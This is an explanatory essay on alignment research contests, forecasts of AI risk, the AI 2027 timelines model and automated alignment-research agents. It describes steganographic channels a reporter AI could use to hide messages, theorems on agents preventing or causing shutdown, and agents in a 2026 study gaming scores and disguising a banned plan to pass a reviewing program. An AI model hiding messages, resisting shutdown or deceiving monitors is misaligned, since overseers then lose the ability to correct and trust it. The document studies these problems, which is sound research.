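ARC objected that the reporter could send the second AI hidden messages. It could encode a great deal of information in the wording of an answer without changing the meaning. It could also encode up to 100 bits in its yes-or-no answers to a hundred questions. If the person doesn't know the true answers, nobody would notice that the reporter's were arbitrary. ARC thinks such channels are essentially always available, so proposals that failed in this way also received only honourable mentions.

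Some entrants had anticipated this and restricted the reporter to a few possible answers, which had to be consistent with one another. ARC then described a subtler code, in which the reporter gives a consistent made-up story about everything the video leaves open, and the choice of story encodes the message. Facts about the far side of the moon would be ideal for this, because nothing in the vault constrains them. A developer could refuse to ask about the moon, but video of a possible break-in also leaves many relevant details open, including whether the break-in happened.

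ARC was not sure that any real system could compute such a code efficiently. It gave the proposals prizes because it could break them only by making the pessimistic assumption that one could. A prize therefore meant that a method had survived the objections ARC had already listed, and ARC published a new objection to each family of winning methods.

### Prizes and judgment calls

In the first round of the contest, 25 people sent 30 proposals, and eight of them shared $70,000, according to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). The largest award, $20,000, went to Sam Marks, who proposed penalising reporters that change their answers a lot when the world has changed only a little. Suppose a robber slides a screen showing a film of the diamond in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt, and the tenth attempt is the first one too fast for the camera to catch. A direct translator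 would answer almost the same way about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator would switch abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the internal state but greatly changes what it represents.

By the end, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. About 16% of proposals won a prize, a much higher share than on InnoCentive, but firms there were paying for solutions.

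ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) reports that several submissions contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to ARC's researchers, but that most explored approaches they had already considered. ARC had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Sixteen individuals or teams won recognition for versions of the same proposal, about a second AI. The 197 submissions were therefore much less varied than 197 independent attempts would have been.

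ARC wrote that it had to make "many fuzzy judgment calls", that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had undoubtedly made mistakes. One family of proposals let the reporter look at only a limited part of the predictor. The counterexample to these proposals had the same structure as one already on the list but was not identical, and the rules did not settle whether it counted as new. ARC also warned that failing to win a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value.

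### Checking a refutation

As in the contests for failures, one case could refute a proposal, but no number of cases could prove that a method works. A reader who follows the hidden-message objection can see the difficulty without knowing who raised it. ARC also offered prizes for proposals that came with new counterexamples. Outsiders' refutations should therefore be easier to accept than their solutions, even on parts of alignment that have no criterion for a solution.

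In ARC's contest, however, even the refutations were partly a matter of judgment, because the cases were imaginary. Judges in Palisade's contest for misbehaving agents could rerun the same agent, but ARC's judges had to decide whether a world could exist where, for example, imitating a person is always far simpler than translating the predictor's state. Nobody had built a system like the one in the example, and ARC said such situations might or might not come up in practice. An entrant who thought the assumed world impossible would have had to argue a fuzzy question with the people awarding the prizes.

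These counterexamples also show only that a method fails in the worst case. The method might still work on every system anyone builds, and a developer who dropped it because of an imagined failure could lose something useful. But a method may also remain unrefuted only because nobody has thought hard enough about it, and ARC had just two researchers when the contest began.

### Theorems and sketches

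A mathematical refutation avoids the problem of imaginary worlds, at least until someone applies it to a real system. Maximilian Snyder sent one to the AI Alignment Awards, a contest that closed in May 2023. The organisers wanted mainly to attract people who had not worked on alignment. They set two problems:

- **Goal misgeneralisation:** an AI system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained on game levels where a coin always lies at the far right may learn to run right instead of learning to get the coin.
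- **The shutdown problem:** a capable AI system may resist attempts to turn it off, since it can't pursue its goal once it is off.

The contest drew 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000. Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable requirements on an agent conflict. The first is that, between two actions with the same chance of shutdown, the agent prefers the one that serves its goal better on average. The second is that the agent prefers one action to another if it serves the goal better both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't. An agent that meets the second requirement will not sacrifice anything to change its chance of being shut down.

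Snyder's proof uses a choice among four actions. The numbers below are illustrative, and value means how well an action serves the agent's goal.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Value if shut down | Value if not | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 9 | 0 | 8.1 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 10 | 1.9 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 9 | 8.1 |
| D | 10% | 10 | 1 | 1.9 |

A and B carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher average, so the agent must prefer A to B. B is better than C in both cases, so the agent must prefer B to C. By the same reasoning, it must prefer C to D, and D to A. Its preferences are circular, so it has no best action.

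Anyone can check this with a calculator, without knowing who Snyder is. Nate Soares, a judge who had co-written an early paper on the shutdown problem, expected the result to be a useful tool. A researcher can ask which of the two requirements any proposed solution gives up.

Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for two theorems and a proposed solution. The problem was to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Suppose an agent prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the button. If it doesn't mind tampering with the button as such, and its choices meet five fairly standard consistency conditions, it will reliably try to prevent a press, because that makes the outcome it prefers more likely. Under the same conditions, an agent with the opposite preference will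 try to cause a press. Thornley's entry argued that the more useful an agent is, the more situations there are in which it will try to prevent or cause a press.

Thornley's solution was to give up completeness, the standard assumption that an agent comparing two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Any small improvement to one option ends exact indifference. He proposed agents with no preference between being shut down early and being shut down late, even after a small improvement to either. To train them, a developer would put an agent in the same situation many times and reward it for balancing its choices between the alternatives. Soares praised Thornley for splitting the problem into assumptions and arguing about which ones to weaken, but wanted a shorter entry that explored the consequences in more depth.

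The judges praised the three winning entries on goal misgeneralisation for different reasons. Thane Ruthenis received $11,000 for a mathematical framework describing how a system comes to pursue something correlated with the intended goal. John Wentworth, one of the judges, did not find the proposal particularly promising, and noted that Ruthenis agreed, but said it showed an unusually strong grasp of the issue. Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa received $6,000 for suggesting a series of simpler and simpler models of an agent, ending with one small enough to check completely. Richard Ngo, another judge, called the entry rough but said its ideas might prove promising with further investigation. Paul de Font-Reaulx received $5,000 for an idea about the hierarchical structure of human values, which Wentworth found new and interesting but hardly developed technically.

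Soares could say what the two theorems established, while Wentworth and Ngo mostly praised the sketches for their understanding and potential. Part of this difference may come from the judges, since different people commented on the theorems and the sketches. The prize money also separated the entries less clearly than the comments did, since Ruthenis received as much as Snyder.

Some winners were already in the field. Ruthenis had won recognition in ARC's contest. Ethan Perez, who also helped run the Inverse Scaling Prize, won with three colleagues for a paper on using language models to write tests of other language models. Perez was an adviser to the Awards, so the organisers gave the money for that entry only to his colleagues.

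### Thornley's later work

Thornley is the clearest case of someone bringing another discipline's methods to the problem. He was a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and his theorems use decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. He already had some connection to the field, since the institute's researchers also studied risks to humanity's long-term future.

After the contest, Thornley revised his entry into a shorter post, *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*. In April 2024, *Philosophical Studies* accepted a paper based on the theorems, and the published version, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), contains three of them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), he developed the solution and proved that, under some further conditions, agents of the proposed kind would ignore how likely they were to be shut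 down at different times and pursue their goals as usual. He calls the general approach of using ideas from decision theory to design and train AI agents "constructive decision theory".

Other researchers have taken up Thornley's work. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained game-playing agents and language models in this way, with Thornley, by then at MIT, as a co-author. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses the same three-part shutdown problem and defends incomplete preferences. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI agents resist shutdown, cites three of Thornley's papers. This shows that researchers in the field found the ideas worth using, but it doesn't show that the ideas make AI systems safer.

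Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts Thornley's proof but disputes its relevance to catastrophic risk. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when asked. Similarly, an agent might prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once asked, partly because the request is evidence that carrying on could have terrible results. Thornley's theorem covers an agent that has received no such request, and assumes that the agent doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself. An agent that cared about people's wishes would object to tampering after a request. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an aversion to tampering into an agent directly. Thorstad replies that developers would need to do so only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore an emphatic warning about a catastrophe, and he thinks the claim that it would be willing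 still needs an argument.

He also thinks the proposed solution has a serious drawback. In one of his examples, a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins. An agent trained by Cullen and colleagues' method leaves the length of the game to chance, and would still do so if the longer game offered a thousand more coins. Cullen and colleagues know about this limitation, because they score an agent on how well it does at each game length, not on its total coins.

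A philosopher's proof quickly passed one kind of check because a competent reader can follow each step. Whether its assumptions describe real AI agents is still a fuzzy question, and another philosopher disagreed with him about it three years after the contest.

### Criticism of the judges

When the organisers announced the Awards, some researchers objected to the panel. One commenter counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference among the four senior judges, and thought established researchers would find this very odd. Sam Bowman, a language-model researcher who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, agreed. He expected the judging to be fair, but thought that large prizes, subjective criteria and judges from a small, insular community would look suspicious to established researchers, which could cancel out much of the contest's benefit. He said the Inverse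 Scaling Prize had some of the same problems, though its more precise scoring rubric and larger, more varied panel reduced them.

The organisers replied that few people had thought seriously about the two problems. Panel members had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation and a foundational paper on the shutdown problem. The organisers agreed that measurable criteria and a diverse panel are better, other things being equal, but said that researchers had not yet defined these problems precisely enough to measure success. They had consulted several machine learning researchers beforehand, none of whom had found the panel extremely weird. The first commenter still predicted that most people in his own laboratory would react badly.

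Koen Holtman, who had written several papers on designing AI systems that accept correction, associated the judges Soares and Wentworth with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment. He called this a minority opinion in the field and wondered how more modest proposals would fare. Holtman considered the technical side of the shutdown problem mostly solved, so he and the judges disagreed about what was left to do. He also found it strange that the rules of a research contest had about ten undergraduate and graduate students screen the essays, and he volunteered to join the panel.

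None of the critics identified a good entry that the judges had rejected. Their objections concern errors that judges share, and neither the required blind grading nor more judges with the same outlook would remove those errors. If the panel had a blind spot, it would be most likely to hurt outsiders with unfamiliar approaches, and the results would not show it.

### Attempts to recruit newcomers

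Earlier and later efforts to bring new people into alignment research had trouble reaching people from distant fields. The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds from November 2017 to the end of 2018 and paid for almost any kind of published idea about alignment. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, report more than 40 entries and six winners in the first round. Four of the six worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute or the Foundational Research Institute, which already studied risks from advanced AI, and the other two had no affiliation. The judges did not like the main proposal from John Maxwell, one of the unaffiliated winners, but found his accompanying ideas intriguing.

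*2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* reports that the four rounds paid out $60,000 and that entries fell to 37, 12 and then 10 in the later rounds. Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize because of the decline (*Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*, 2019). Some people said they had stopped entering, or never started, because the winners seemed to be professionals who would have done the work anyway. But Scott Garrabrant, who won first prize in the first round for classifying the ways Goodhart's law can operate, said he probably would not have finished that work without the contest.

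One reader commented that, as far as he could see, no winner had a full-time project outside alignment. Alexander Turner, a third-round winner, replied that he had been taking courses and researching how to design molecules by computer, and had worked out his entry in his spare time. He later published theorems on when AI agents tend to seek power, which other researchers have built on. So the prize rewarded at least one newcomer who went on to do influential work. After this discussion, Slepnev concluded that a prize for the best work was not the best use of the money. He thought beginners needed gradual rewards, perhaps a flat subsidy for studying and mentoring.

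Four years later Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, tried mentoring. It worried that most newcomers learned alignment from established researchers and came to share their view of the problem. Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) describes its programme, Refine, which paid five people to develop their own approaches for three months. They spent two weeks studying alignment and the history and philosophy of science, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and revising. A generalist gave the feedback so that participants would not simply adopt a senior researcher's agenda. Two of the five had already had a lot of contact with the field, two had thought about alignment independently, and one was fairly new to it.

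Conjecture's Refine programme aimed to produce researchers with radically different agendas. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), none of the five participants met that standard. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing ones. One was still working out an approach, one had moved to helping the field grow, and one wanted more training first. All five said they would highly recommend the programme, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. Conjecture decided not to run Refine again.

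Conjecture explained the score partly by saying it had recruited the wrong people. It had advertised on websites and chat groups used by effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where alignment was already a common topic, and had attracted similar applicants. Its organiser wrote that it could never have ended up with a linguist or a sociologist that way. The score is weak evidence about outsiders because the programme recruited hardly any. Another fellowship, PIBBSS, recruited from a wider range of fields, but Conjecture reports that it too had trouble with people from those furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences.

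## Outsiders' forecasts and arguments about AI risk

Many outsiders who write about AI judge how risky it is without proposing a way to make it safe. How much weight a reader should give their judgments depends partly on whether events will show who was right, and how soon. When an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, people who had forecast the date could see how accurate they were. A forecast of human extinction by 2100 will also prove right or wrong, but too late to help anyone deciding what to do now. Some arguments may never be settled, such as the claim that human evolution is a poor guide to how AI systems will develop.

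In forecasting, a question resolves when events settle it. People usually want to know whether someone who did well on resolved questions deserves trust on unresolved ones.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 specialists and 89 superforecasters to predict near and distant events. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on politics and economics, so they were the outsiders on AI. The specialists worked on various threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and pandemics, and only some were experts on AI.

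The tournament ran from June to October. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for persuasive reasons. Because it could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts, on distant questions it rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast.

A catastrophe meant an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survive. These were the median estimates for 2100, with AI specialists' figures in the two rows on AI:

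| Event by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Superforecasters and specialists differed more about AI than about any other threat, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. When the institute asked superforecasters to suppose that AI matching or transforming human work would arrive by 2070, their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI more than quadrupled, to about 1%, which was still a third of the specialists' figure. Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the threats.

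Few participants changed their minds over four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI fit the second explanation, since their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

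Some participants blamed the format instead. One wrote that exchanging written comments had never changed their mind on anything so complicated, and wished they could have set up calls. The discussion also covered dozens of questions, which left little time for the main disagreements about AI.

Neither group's median is a reliable measure of its profession's views. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The medians may also depend on how the question was asked. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages and showed different examples. Participants who had thought about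 the subject for years were probably less affected by such changes, but nobody has run the same comparison on them.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual AI outcomes. Three of the questions concerned benchmarks: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects; and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts.

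| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the outsiders were further off. On average, the specialists gave the actual outcomes a probability of 24.6% and the outsiders 9.7%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in the specialists' favour. Multiplying the probabilities across the four questions would give about 65 to 1, but only if the questions were independent. All four depended on how fast the same kind of AI system improved, so the ratio of averages seems a fairer measure.

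Across all 38 questions, the specialists lost this advantage: superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists answering questions in their own fields, and the small differences were not statistically significant. This is partly because specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, and were closer to the truth about AI but further from it about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among specialists. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million.

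Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters could not beat either of two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to assume the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It did slightly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend.

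The institute then compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate.

### From resolved questions to unresolved ones

A good forecasting record is evidence of skill only if it is better than a simple rule would have produced. Superforecasters earned their reputation by beating simple rules on one kind of question. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament that a team of them won, which the research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournament's questions usually concerned political events less than a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill someone in 2013. The organisers chose questions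 for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

Extinction by 2100 is a different sort of question because 2100 was 78 years away when the tournament began, nothing like human extinction has happened before, and most of the argument is over probabilities below 10%. Someone who is good at distinguishing a 30% chance from a 60% one may be bad at distinguishing 0.4% from 3%, and may never have had to try. Psychologists likewise want to know what feedback experts have had before trusting their intuitions.

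Skill might still carry over, but studies of long-range forecasts give little guidance. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders. They conclude that predictability declines over time at a rate that depends on the subject, but nobody knows the rate for AI. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that most older forecasts have no simple rule to compare them with, so it is hard to say whether the questions were difficult.

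Resolved questions can also help decide between two views of the future only if the views disagree about something that resolves. In the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators. The institute later brought sceptical and worried forecasters together to find questions whose answers would narrow their disagreement. The best question they found was expected to close the gap by only about 5%, or one percentage point out of roughly twenty. People can agree about 2030 and still disagree sharply about 2100, and then nothing that happens by 2030 will show which of them is right.

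Even the final outcome would be of little help in judging forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Extinction would leave no one to score them, and survival would barely separate them. A forecast of 0.38% gives survival a 99.62% chance and a forecast of 3% gives it 97%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a ratio of 1.03 to 1. It would take about 86 comparable, independent cases to build up a ratio of 10 to 1.

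Karger and colleagues used participants' skill at predicting one another's answers as a possible early sign of reliability. The participants who were best at it gave lower estimates of every risk. But this skill is a proxy for being right about the world, and it fails as a proxy if most people share a mistake.

The tournament's results therefore give some reason to trust AI specialists over superforecasters on how fast AI will improve in the next few years, but little reason to prefer either group on extinction. The next set of nearer-term questions resolves in 2030 and will provide more evidence. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters thought 1% likely and specialists 9%. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute also launched a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry,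 economics and policy, who will make new forecasts about AI roughly every month. Frequent forecasts that resolve soon will help to show which specialists are worth listening to about the near future, but they won't remove the difficulty with the distant future.

### A contest for arguments

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk now called Coefficient Giving, ran a contest for considerations it had missed about when transformative AI might arrive and how likely such AI was to cause a catastrophe (Schukraft 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). It received 135 submissions and gave six of them a total of $225,000. It also awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for the persuasion tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its own view of AI.

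The entries had no solution criterion. A panel of the organisation's own staff chose the ones that had most informed its thinking. Schukraft writes that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, that they sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected, and that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. Winning meant that a small group of readers found an essay useful, not that its conclusion was probably true.

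The judges do not seem to have favoured essays that agreed with them. Judging by their titles, most of the winning essays argued against some reason for alarm. David Wheaton argued that deceptive behaviour by AI systems was less than 1% likely by default, and Michael Cohen that training AI by imitation was probably safe. Quintin Pope, who shared first prize, argued that human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly outpace its alignment. A funder that already believed AI was dangerous had good reason to look for opposing arguments, since it could lose a lot of money by being wrong.

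The other first prize went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow for an essay that used interest rates as evidence about AI. Their tool was a standard relationship from macroeconomics. In simplified form, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction

where γ measures how quickly people lose interest in extra money as they get richer. If people expect to be much richer soon, they would rather spend now than save, so borrowers have to offer them a higher rate. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save either. With γ equal to 1, raising expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds eight percentage points to the rate, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five. So rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they think it will go well or badly.

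Long-term real rates were below 2% when the essay appeared in early 2023, so the three economists concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, aligned or unaligned, within 30 years. They then relied on the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect what people know because anyone who knew better could profit by trading. On that view, someone who confidently expects transformative AI should bet on higher rates or ask why so few investors are doing so.

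This argument shows what an outsider's method can add. Most arguments about AI timelines rely on what AI researchers think, while this one relies on the behaviour of people with money at stake, and a reader can check the interest rates. The investors' judgment is hard to assess for the same reason as the superforecasters'. Investors get constant feedback on company profits and inflation, but they have never had to price an extinction or a sudden tenfold increase in growth, and some may never have considered the question.

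The question is also still open because the 30 years run until 2053. Well-informed generalists in the tournament underestimated AI progress over the following three years, and investors in 2023 may have made the same mistake. A later rise in long-term rates wouldn't prove that investors had changed their minds about AI, because government borrowing and many other things also affect those rates.

### Faults in the AI 2027 model

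An outsider can also contribute by checking an insider's calculation. In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent within about two years. The group also published a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Two months later titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which is almost as long as the model's documentation. The pseudonymous writer is a computational physicist who claims some familiarity with AI but no expertise in it.

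The simpler version of the model starts from work by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability, here 80%. The model started at 15 minutes. In one of its main variants, the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

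45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

Ten doublings take about 29 months, and all later doublings fit into the next 16, so the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. That date does not depend on the starting value. As titotal pointed out, the model would give the same date if today's AI could manage only tasks that take a person a nanosecond.

The AI Futures Project agreed about what the formula does but disputed that it matters. It replied that if AI were that much weaker today, AI's time horizon would presumably also be doubling more slowly, and the whole curve should move later.

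Another problem titotal found was plainly a mistake. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research, by a factor of about 1.1 in early 2025 and 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrives. When titotal ran the calculation backwards, the factor for 2022 came out at around 0.6. That would mean AI tools made research considerably slower than it would have been without them, which makes no sense.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* traced this to an error in the code. The program interpolated the whole research speedup factor when it should have interpolated only the gain above 1. Halfway between the two dates, it used √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, instead of 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87. Research therefore sped up too early in the model, and fixing the error makes the median arrival date nine months later.

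The AI Futures Project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The group addressed all the faults and weaknesses the two found and made a few small improvements of its own. With one forecaster's settings, these changes moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

Anyone who can read the program can confirm the interpolation error. Titotal, a computational physicist, was well trained to find it. Like the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem, Titotal applied ordinary methods from one field to another field's work. The group also corrected Titotal, who had accused it of leaving a parameter out of its write-up and withdrew the accusation when the group showed where the parameter was.

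The group also conceded that one of its arguments for accelerating growth was flawed and that a widely shared graph of AI's progress had not come from the model it seemed to illustrate. It rewrote parts of the documentation that titotal had found misleading, but denied misrepresenting anything.

The most important disagreement remained unresolved. The original model gave a 45% weight to time horizons growing faster than exponentially. Titotal saw almost no evidence for that, and drew six curves that arguably fit the past data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive in less than a year, in ten years or never. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and agreed that the data could not show which curve was right, but concluded that it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would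 have an infinite time horizon by definition, and that exponential growth never reaches infinity. No one could check that argument against the data, because it concerned AI systems that did not yet exist.

Titotal also thinks people should not base major decisions on a model that lacks strong theory or evidence, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that people making decisions such as whether to go to law school have to assume something about when powerful AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

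The corrections pushed the forecast later, but it has since moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's leaders, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that AI has progressed at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the story. So titotal was right about the error, but the error did not show that the story's forecast was far wrong.

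The group now relies less on time horizons, partly because people disagree strongly about whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially. It gives most weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers, and also uses AI companies' revenue. Eli Lifland, who built much of the original model, had set his own median forecast for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's, because he suspected the model contained mistakes that nobody had found. In the later 2026 update, he wrote that his date now looked more accurate than the model's.

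## Tests of AI agents on both kinds of alignment task

No study has given the same human outsiders both crisp and fuzzy alignment tasks and compared the results. Researchers have come closer with AI models. In August 2026, one team had agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix measurable failures in small models. Another team tested whether Opus 4.8 and other models could tell better safety research proposals from worse ones.

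A model is a poor stand-in for an outsider like the crystallographer who solved a toxicology problem. It has read much of the alignment literature, and it knows a little about every field, whereas she knew one distant field in depth. These tests can therefore show how much a solution criterion helps a solver, but not how much being an outsider helps.

### Failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Five agents at a time worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.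 The agents could see one another's scores and reuse one another's code, but they could not use a stronger model to write the training data.

Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a model from 40% to 70% scored 0.5. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of the product of the scores. A method had to help on every benchmark to score well. Scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 give 0.4, compared with 0.57 for an ordinary average, and a single zero makes the whole score zero. The program also disqualified any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

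A method can raise benchmark scores without changing how a model behaves elsewhere, so Chen and colleagues added two checks. They first tested the methods on a hidden benchmark that the agents could not access. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. They then audited the chosen methods with Petri, a tool that holds adversarial conversations with a model to look for the bad behaviour. These methods did better than the untrained model in almost every audit, including on models up to 4.7 times larger. The audit is the stricter check, because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to decide which of the leading methods to audit.

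For comparison, 28 people spent up to eight hours each devising a method for the same benchmarks. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The people had one attempt and never saw a score, while the agents revised their methods after each score. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, compared with only about 1.0 for the best of four, which is roughly the number of human ideas per failure. On three of the seven failures,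 no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat.

A monitor caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), and the researchers excluded these from the reported results. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Other agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, or described a banned plan in innocent terms to get it past the reviewing program. The monitor may have missed other cheating.

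Most of the agents' methods were ordinary, although the theory behind broadcast search would predict that unusual ones did well. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods used the same basic approach, which came from a well-known paper. For each failure, the variety of ideas stayed the same or shrank slightly as scores rose. Agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a language model rated as novel. The winners did at least as well on the benchmarks, but in the audits the novel method was much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Persistence seems to make up for a lack of variety when agents get a score within an hour.

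Anthropic's earlier study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, supports the same conclusion. Nine agents worked on another measurable alignment task, where a score of 1 meant doing as well as a model trained on correct labels. A method that people had tuned scored 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

### Choosing between research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models the fuzzy task of reading two proposals for AI safety experiments and picking the better one. For example, one proposal would test whether noticing side effects such as delays helps an AI agent attack the system monitoring it.

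Nobody ran the experiments, so the correct answers came from researchers' judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals entered the test only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. Limiting how often any proposal could appear left 92 pairs.

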